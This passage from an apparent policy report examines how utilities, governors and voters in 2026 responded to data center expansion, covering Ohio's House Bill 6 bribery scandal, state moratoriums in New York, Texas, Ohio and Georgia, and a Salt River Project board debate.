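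Power companies may sympathize with AI developers without lobbying for them. Matthew Leggett, an energy lobbyist at the law firm K&L Gates, told Cama that companies generally support the push by President Trump and others to "win the AI race". He added that investors need political conditions to stay favorable. A limit on frontier AI could threaten those conditions, but a utility has a more immediate interest in the state commission that decides whether it can recover its costs.

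### Executives who want distance from data centers

Some power executives don't want the demand. According to Utility Dive, Joe Nolan, the chief executive of Eversource, said on a May 2026 earnings call that he was "not interested" in data centers coming to the company's New England territory. He said they would only raise the price of energy and had no value to any of its customers.

This is easier for Eversource to say because its states have restructured their power markets, so it earns its money mostly from wires. It would earn a return on new lines for data centers but not on new power plants. Electricity in New England is also expensive. One Eversource subsidiary received an average of $112.71 per MWh for its wholesale sales in the first quarter, up about 14% in a year. Customers already unhappy about their bills would probably blame the utility for any further increase. Nolan's remarks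 are good evidence that not all utilities want data centers, but he wasn't supporting a law to stop them elsewhere.

Other utilities changed how they talked about data centers without changing their plans much. By mid-2026, Utility Dive quoted an observer who saw the conversation moving from finding growth to making sure that customers and policymakers would accept the cost. Lutz found that after the November elections, executives stressed other sources of growth and also told investors that they shared the public's concern about affordability and had good relations with incoming officials.

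This fits what utilities need from state governments. In most states the governor appoints the commissioners who set a utility's rates, and in others voters elect them. A utility that campaigned against a new governor's pause on data centers could get a less favorable ruling in its next rate case, and that ruling may be worth more to it than the sales the pause would delay. AI companies face no such commission, so they can be more openly hostile to a pause.

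The softer tone might mean that utilities have accepted slower growth, or only that they are pursuing the same growth more quietly. Duke and Southern did not cut their capital plans after the elections, and the speeches are not evidence of what happens in private meetings with lawmakers. In an earlier Ohio case, a power company's public conduct gave little idea of what it was doing.

### Ohio's House Bill 6

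In 2018, a subsidiary of FirstEnergy went bankrupt and announced it would close its two Ohio reactors, Perry and Davis-Besse. Cheap natural gas had lowered the price of their power. FirstEnergy and the subsidiary had already spent years asking state and federal officials for help.

They then paid about $60 million, through a chain of accounts, to a nonprofit called Generation Now. The nonprofit did not have to disclose its donors, and Larry Householder, a Republican state representative, secretly controlled it. Householder used the money to help elect allies who made him speaker of the Ohio House in January 2019. Six months later the legislature passed House Bill 6. The law put a charge on every customer's electricity bill to raise about $150 million a year for the reactors from 2021 to 2027, just over $1 billion in total. It also subsidized two old coal plants and weakened the state's renewable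 energy and efficiency requirements. When opponents tried to put the law to a public vote, Generation Now paid for a campaign that helped stop them from collecting enough signatures.

The return would have been about $17 for each dollar paid to Generation Now. One corporate family expected most of the gain, so it was willing to pay for the whole campaign, as Olson's theory predicts. A limit on frontier AI would spread its costs much more thinly across power companies. A state bill that threatened a single large plant or campus would be more like the Ohio case.

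Federal agents arrested Householder in July 2020, a year after the law passed, and FirstEnergy fired its chief executive that October. In 2021 the company admitted to the payments and agreed to pay a $230 million penalty. It also admitted paying $4.3 million to a consultant shortly before the governor made him chairman of the state's utility commission. A jury convicted Householder of racketeering conspiracy in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

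A state court blocked the reactor charge before customers paid any of it, and lawmakers repealed it in March 2021 but left the coal subsidy in place until 2025. The law still seems to have affected the reactors, because their owner withdrew its plan to close them as soon as the bill passed. Power prices were about to rise when lawmakers repealed the charge. Vistra bought both plants in 2024, and Meta, one of the largest AI companies, has since agreed to buy their output. The reactors might have closed without House Bill 6.

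The Ohio payments went undisclosed because they passed through a nonprofit that could hide its donors. Such nonprofits are still legal, so power companies could be privately supporting the campaigns against data center halts even if none take part publicly. One company's crime is not a reason to presume that they are. Prosecutors proved the Ohio payments with bank records, recordings and the testimony of people who took part.

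House Bill 6 also included a less noticed provision that would have fixed part of the revenue of FirstEnergy's Ohio utilities at its 2018 level. If customers bought less electricity, the utilities could charge them more to make up the difference. Chuck Jones, then the chief executive, told investors that the provision made about a third of the company somewhat recession-proof. Lawmakers repealed it too, but it suggests what utilities might ask for if AI demand fell. A legislature can order households to cover a utility's lost revenue, and a utility with that guarantee would have much less reason to care whether AI slowed.

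## Have governments slowed data center construction despite these commitments?

Governments tried to slow data center construction in 2026 despite the money that power companies had committed. New York paused permits for the largest sites, and a Republican governor held up connections to the Texas grid. Texas, Ohio and Georgia, where utilities plan some of the country's largest building programs, elected governors who had promised some kind of pause. Most of these measures have wide exemptions or have yet to begin.

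| Place | Legal form | What it stops | What it spares | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Executive order, July 14 | State environmental permits for data centers of 50 MW or more | Complete applications; research, education, medical and manufacturing sites | In force until a state study ends |
| Texas (grid) | Governor's directive, August 3 | Grid approvals for data centers of 75 MW or more | Sites that don't use the grid | Apparently still in force |
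| Texas (permits) | Governor's letter, September 21 | State air and other environmental permits | Nothing announced | Ended November 16 |
| Pennsylvania | Executive order, August 18 | Nothing outright; slows permits for sites that reject state standards | Earlier applications | In force |
| Texas (promised) | Moratorium | New approvals, until lawmakers act | Projects already approved | Governor-elect takes office January 19, 2027 |
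| Ohio (promised) | Conditional moratorium | Sites that fail the conditions | Sites that meet them | Governor-elect takes office January 11, 2027 |
| Georgia (promised) | Statewide pause | New data centers | Existing data centers | Governor-elect takes office in January 2027 |
| Ohio towns and cities | Ballot measures, November 3 | Mostly large sites within local borders | Varies | Voters approved 21 |

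### New York

New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on June 4, 2026, covering state permits for data centers with peak demand of 20 MW or more. Governor Kathy Hochul neither signed nor vetoed it, and six weeks later she issued Executive Order 62, which set a higher threshold of 50 MW. State environmental regulators must now put on hold every application for a discretionary permit, which officials may refuse on its merits, unless they had judged the application complete before the order. Developers can still get routine permits and local permits, according to *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), a client note from the law firm Davis Polk.

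Hochul said the pause would last about a year, but the order has no fixed deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). The pause ends when the state finishes studying data centers' effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities. The order also directs the state's utility department to consider making data centers pay into an insurance pool against stranded costs. As of late November, Hochul had not signed or vetoed the stricter bill, and she has until the end of the year to do so, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026).

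New York gave up less by pausing data center construction than Texas or Georgia would. The state had 148 data centers in February and six more in planning, according to Pew Research Center figures in Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026). Developers had asked to connect nearly 12 GW, but requests don't reliably predict what opens. Hochul was the first governor to impose a statewide moratorium. Maine's legislature had passed one in April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it.

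### Texas

In Texas, where many data centers are already planned, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit on August 3 of every data center trying to connect to the grid and said that none could move forward until the audit was finished, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). ERCOT, the grid operator, suspended its first group study of large loads and stopped approving data centers of 75 MW or more to start drawing power. The Texas pause could therefore keep a finished data center from operating, whereas New York's order exempts projects whose paperwork was complete. In September, Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centers.

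The permit pause has clearly ended, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, but as of November 28 there was no public sign that ERCOT had resumed approvals. Two advocacy groups found that the state environmental regulator had cleared some data center construction permits during the pause, and the agency then suspended those permits and shut down its automated filing system, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The first permit after the pause appears to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion data center at its Starbase site, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

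ERCOT's audit has more than 250 questions about power, water, tax breaks and effects on neighbors. By December 3, 95% of the projects had replied, but only six had agreed to let the state publish their answers, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT's reports are due on December 10, and the state utility commission will discuss them on December 17.

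Much of what the audit is delaying might never have opened anyway. In September, ERCOT conditionally put projects totaling 66 GW in the top tier of its group study and excluded 302 GW. Veluppillai and Painter, analysts at the research firm Capstone, thought the audit was mainly a response to political pressure before Abbott's reelection bid. They expected no further restrictions if he won.

Abbott lost the Texas governor's race to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who promised to ban all data center approvals until the legislature passes laws to protect residents, according to *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor's race*, a Reuters story published by CNA. She has since said she doesn't think she can stop projects already approved, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*. A majority of the state senate has signed on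 to a bill, SB 338, that would set rules on cooling, water reporting, the grid and tax breaks from September 1, 2027. If it passes in the spring session, a pause from inauguration day until the rules take effect would last a little over seven months. If lawmakers fail to agree, the pause could last much longer, because their next regular session is in 2029.

Oncor doesn't seem to expect that, and its planned spending is still rising. T&D World reported that its chief executive, Allen Nye, told investors two days after the vote that the debate was mainly about how to support growth while protecting the grid, communities and water.

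### Ohio and Georgia

Both candidates for governor of Ohio promised to restrict data center construction. Amy Acton, the Democrat, proposed a moratorium on any data center that does not meet her conditions, which WVXU's *Democrat running for Ohio governor calls for conditional moratorium* (2026) lists as union labor, environmental standards, community benefit agreements, full payment of utility costs and no secrecy agreements. Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican, said he would halt projects on his first day in office until lawmakers set rules that included free electricity for nearby residents. Acton won and repeated her promise that week, citing electricity bills, according to K99.1FM's *Governor-elect Dr. Amy Acton speaks on plans for Ohio following election win* (2026).

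Ohio's governor appoints the utility commission and one member of the board that approves energy projects, and influences who gets state incentives. As governor, Acton could make building harder for developers who refuse her conditions, but a complete halt would probably require a new law.

The group Conserve Ohio wants a complete halt. Organizer Austin Baurichter called the word "conditional" political doublespeak because it leaves Ohio open to data centers. The group is collecting signatures for a constitutional amendment that would ban data centers above 25 MW. By mid-November it had about 150,000, roughly a third of the more than 459,000 it will need after record turnout raised the requirement, according to WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026).

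Local voters have gone further than the governors. They backed limits almost everywhere on November 3. Ohio had the most measures of any state, and 12 of them were city charter amendments prohibiting the largest data centers, according to WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026). A charter ban has no planned end, unlike a governor's pause, but it applies only within the city, so a developer may need to move just a few miles. Some measures set conditions instead of a ban. For example, the village of Perry will hold developers financially responsible for the jobs and tax revenue they promise.

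Georgia's legislature ended its 2026 session without passing any data center rules, although members of both parties had seemed eager to pass some. Keisha Lance Bottoms, the Democratic candidate for governor, then campaigned for a statewide pause on new data centers while officials assess their effects, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Where they stand* (2026). Her Republican opponent, Rick Jackson, preferred to let local governments reject projects. Bottoms won, and a newly elected member of the state utility commission also supports a moratorium, according to WSB-TV's *Newly elected PSC member supports data center moratorium* (2026). The commission can't stop a county from approving a data center, but it decides which power plants Georgia Power may build to supply it.

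These states were typical. The Associated Press' *AI Data Centers Took a Beating* (2026) reported that Data Center Watch, a research project, had checked the positions of 34 winning candidates for governor by November 7. Of these, 32 supported tougher rules on data centers and 12 supported bans or moratoriums.

### The debate at Salt River Project

In November 2026, elected board members of Salt River Project (SRP), a publicly owned power and water utility in the Phoenix area, asked staff whether they could pause new agreements to connect data centers. SRP plans to grow by 4,700 MW by 2035, and one director, Krista O'Brien, had heard that data centers would account for 3,000 MW (64%) of that. The utility's chief legal executive, Michael O'Connor, thought the figure plausible, according to KJZZ's *SRP board members weighing benefits of data center moratorium*.

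O'Connor said SRP probably couldn't adopt a moratorium because of its obligation to serve. There are exceptions for safety, and Kathy Mohr-Almeida, another director, asked whether they could cover AI itself, citing reports of a 10% to 25% chance that it eliminates humanity. O'Connor didn't dispute that such reports exist, but said that SRP's legal role is narrow and that such questions are for the legislature or the communities themselves.

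This reading of the law is probably right, since a safety exception in utility law most likely concerns hazards such as faulty wiring. It also means that a utility could not refuse to supply power in order to slow AI, even if its directors wanted to. Few other officials who considered pauses in 2026 mentioned extinction. They mostly talked about bills, water and land.

The obligation to serve still allows some delays. AEP's Ohio utility stopped accepting new data centers while regulators considered its special tariff, according to Signal Statewide's *Data centers*. It had received requests for another 30,000 MW in an area with a peak of about 4,000 MW. Ohio's law differs from Arizona's, and AEP was waiting for a ruling on price, not trying to keep data centers away.

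Ken Clark, an SRP director, found it hard to believe that other customers weren't paying for plants the utility would not otherwise have built. John Tucker, SRP's director of financial strategy, replied that the utility collects collateral up front for the estimated cost of meeting 80% of a data center's peak demand, plus collateral for transmission. Some data centers have received infrastructure bills of more than $100 million. Tucker said they pay more than it costs to serve them.

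If that collateral covers construction costs, it offers far more protection than usual. For the $1 billion plant in the earlier examples, 80% would be $800 million, while typical collateral would be $80 million to $167 million. SRP has good reason to ask for so much because it has no shareholders to absorb part of a loss. The protection would weaken if SRP returned the money after a few years, or if the plants cost much more than estimated.

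### How electricity bills became the main argument

The politics shifted with the November 2025 elections. In Georgia, two Democrats won seats on the utility commission by campaigning against rate increases, the party's first wins there since 2007. Abigail Spanberger won the governorship of Virginia after promising that technology companies would pay their share of grid upgrades, and Mikie Sherrill won New Jersey's after promising to freeze electricity rates. Silverberg and Price (2025), in *Data Centers’ Collision Course with the Ballot Box*, saw these results as the beginnings of a coalition against data centers for the 2026 midterms.

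Rising power prices, which voters could see on their bills, gave the candidates an issue to campaign on. Power costs on the PJM grid, which covers Virginia and New Jersey, had set records two years in a row, largely because of data centers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Election Shocks Underscore Power Bills as New Political Risk* (2025).

By 2026 the argument had spread. Hochul's order cited utility bills along with water and noise. Candidates spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, and Democrats outspent Republicans by more than three to one. In a national exit poll, 76% of voters opposed a new data center in their community. In April, nearly 53% of likely Republican primary voters in Georgia also disapproved of one in their community, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Bottoms, Jackson clash over data centers. Both have history with the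 industry* (2026).

People complained about water as well as bills. Clayton Tucker, who won the race for Texas agriculture commissioner, credited his victory to ranchers' fears about water. The Associated Press noted that data centers weren't among the top issues for most voters, so opposition to them can't explain the Democratic victories by itself.

Elections solve much of the organizing problem that Olson's theory predicts for ratepayers, because candidates pay for the campaign and a household only has to vote. Some states also pay for a permanent advocate, such as the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, which supported AEP's data center tariff. Georgia voters elect the utility commissioners directly, so ratepayers there can remove the people who approve a utility's plans. Ratepayers can therefore oppose the power companies as an organized interest, at least when bills are rising.

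Silverberg and Price argue that data centers' actual effect on bills may not matter politically, because attacking large technology companies could be popular even where that effect is negligible. If so, proof that data centers cover their own costs would not end the opposition, though it might still persuade enough officials to end a pause.

### What has held governments back

The federal government has backed construction throughout. President Trump called data centers a "golden goose" and warned that communities rejecting them risk becoming poor, according to Fox 5 Atlanta's *Warnock, Kemp clash over Georgia data center boom* (2026). After the elections, Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett said in an interview that there was plenty of room for growth. In some accounts, he added that communities should decide, according to Freedom Bunker's *Texas Governor-Elect Wants Data Center Pause;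 White House Says ‘Communities’ Should Decide* (2026), but the outlet could not find a recording to check.

A national halt to construction remains unlikely. Most lawmakers in both parties rejected one in the spring. Democrats will control Congress from January, and Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia has called for a moratorium, but Trump could veto any bill.

Rules that exempt projects already under way are the closest thing to evidence that existing commitments restrain governments. New York's order, Pennsylvania's order and Hinojosa's plan all spare approved or advanced projects. These exemptions also protect power companies, because the data centers they are already building for can still open. But a governor would have reason enough to exempt approved projects without any pressure from a utility, because canceling them would risk lawsuits from developers.

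The Texas grid pause shows that a governor can delay advanced projects, but the state resumed issuing permits less than two weeks after the election, before the audit was finished. According to CNA's *Texas resumes issuing data center air permits, regulator says*, TD Cowen analysts thought the restart would make it harder for Hinojosa to reach an early deal with developers, because her supporters would push for a firm stand.

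Elsewhere, the visible resistance to restrictions has come from interests other than utilities. In Illinois, a bill to regulate data centers' energy and water use stalled again in the fall, and environmental groups blamed proposals from organized labor and the data center industry, according to CBS News' *Data center inaction* (2026). Georgia's departing governor, Brian Kemp, called a statewide moratorium irresponsible, partly because of tax revenue and partly because he feared China would win the AI race, according to Statesboro Herald's *Kemp touts data centers, calls AI 'scary' but essential*. He did not mention utilities' investments in the remarks the paper quoted.

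Virginia, the largest data center market, has relied on state cost rules. Local governments there can act on their own, and in September the Loudoun County board voted to pause new applications, according to a headline on the page of DCD's article *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

Pennsylvania's approach may be the easiest for power companies to accept because it steers developers toward buying more electricity supply, which is what those companies sell. A data center that agrees to the state's standards, including bringing or buying enough new capacity to match its peak demand, can get its environmental permits in stages. One that refuses must first get its local approvals, and then receives no state permit until the regulator has reviewed every application.

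### What a halt on buildings does to AI

A construction moratorium delays new computing capacity in one place, but it doesn't restrict which models a company trains on its existing chips or how it uses those models. New York regulates data center construction and AI development separately. On the day of the moratorium, Governor Hochul announced an office that will first look at regulating advanced AI development, including a way for developers to report critical safety incidents, according to WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026). In November, while the moratorium was in force, she vetoed a bill that would have required AI services to warn users that answers might be wrong.

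Developers can also build elsewhere. Tech:NYC, a trade group that represents Google and Meta, warned that a 12-month pause would push investment out of New York, according to WXXI News' *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026). An industry representative in Ohio gave a similar warning. Both have an interest in making this claim, but it is believable because many developers already have applications in several states. Moving still delays a project if the new site needs grid studies and transmission lines. It also becomes harder as more states adopt pauses, particularly if Texas does, since Goldman Sachs estimates that it has about a quarter of planned US capacity.

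A data center can also avoid a grid pause by building its own gas plant, because it doesn't need ERCOT's approval to connect if it stays off the grid. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, found that the Texas projects being built have their own power and a customer, and gives a Chevron plant for Microsoft as an example. The plant would still need an air permit, so the eight-week permit pause could delay a project that the grid pause could not. A long grid pause could be worse for a wires company like Oncor than for AI companies, which could keep building while Oncor lost their business.

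Davis Polk suggested that clients consider redesigning projects to stay below New York's 50 MW limit. That is practical for inference sites but much less so for campuses that train the largest models. A size threshold can therefore restrict frontier training more than inference, although New York's order was not designed to do that. The order also covers large cloud computing sites that have little to do with AI.

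A pause on new permits would have little effect on AI companies' computing or on power companies before 2028, but investors can react sooner. On November 5, amid fears that Democratic victories would bring moratoriums, the Nasdaq index fell more than 5% by midday, and a Morgan Stanley index of companies that rent out AI computing fell 12%, Freedom Bunker reported. Investors had other worries that day, including how AI companies would pay for their expansion. But if the threat of state pauses makes lenders and shareholders more cautious, it could slow building even in states that welcome data centers.
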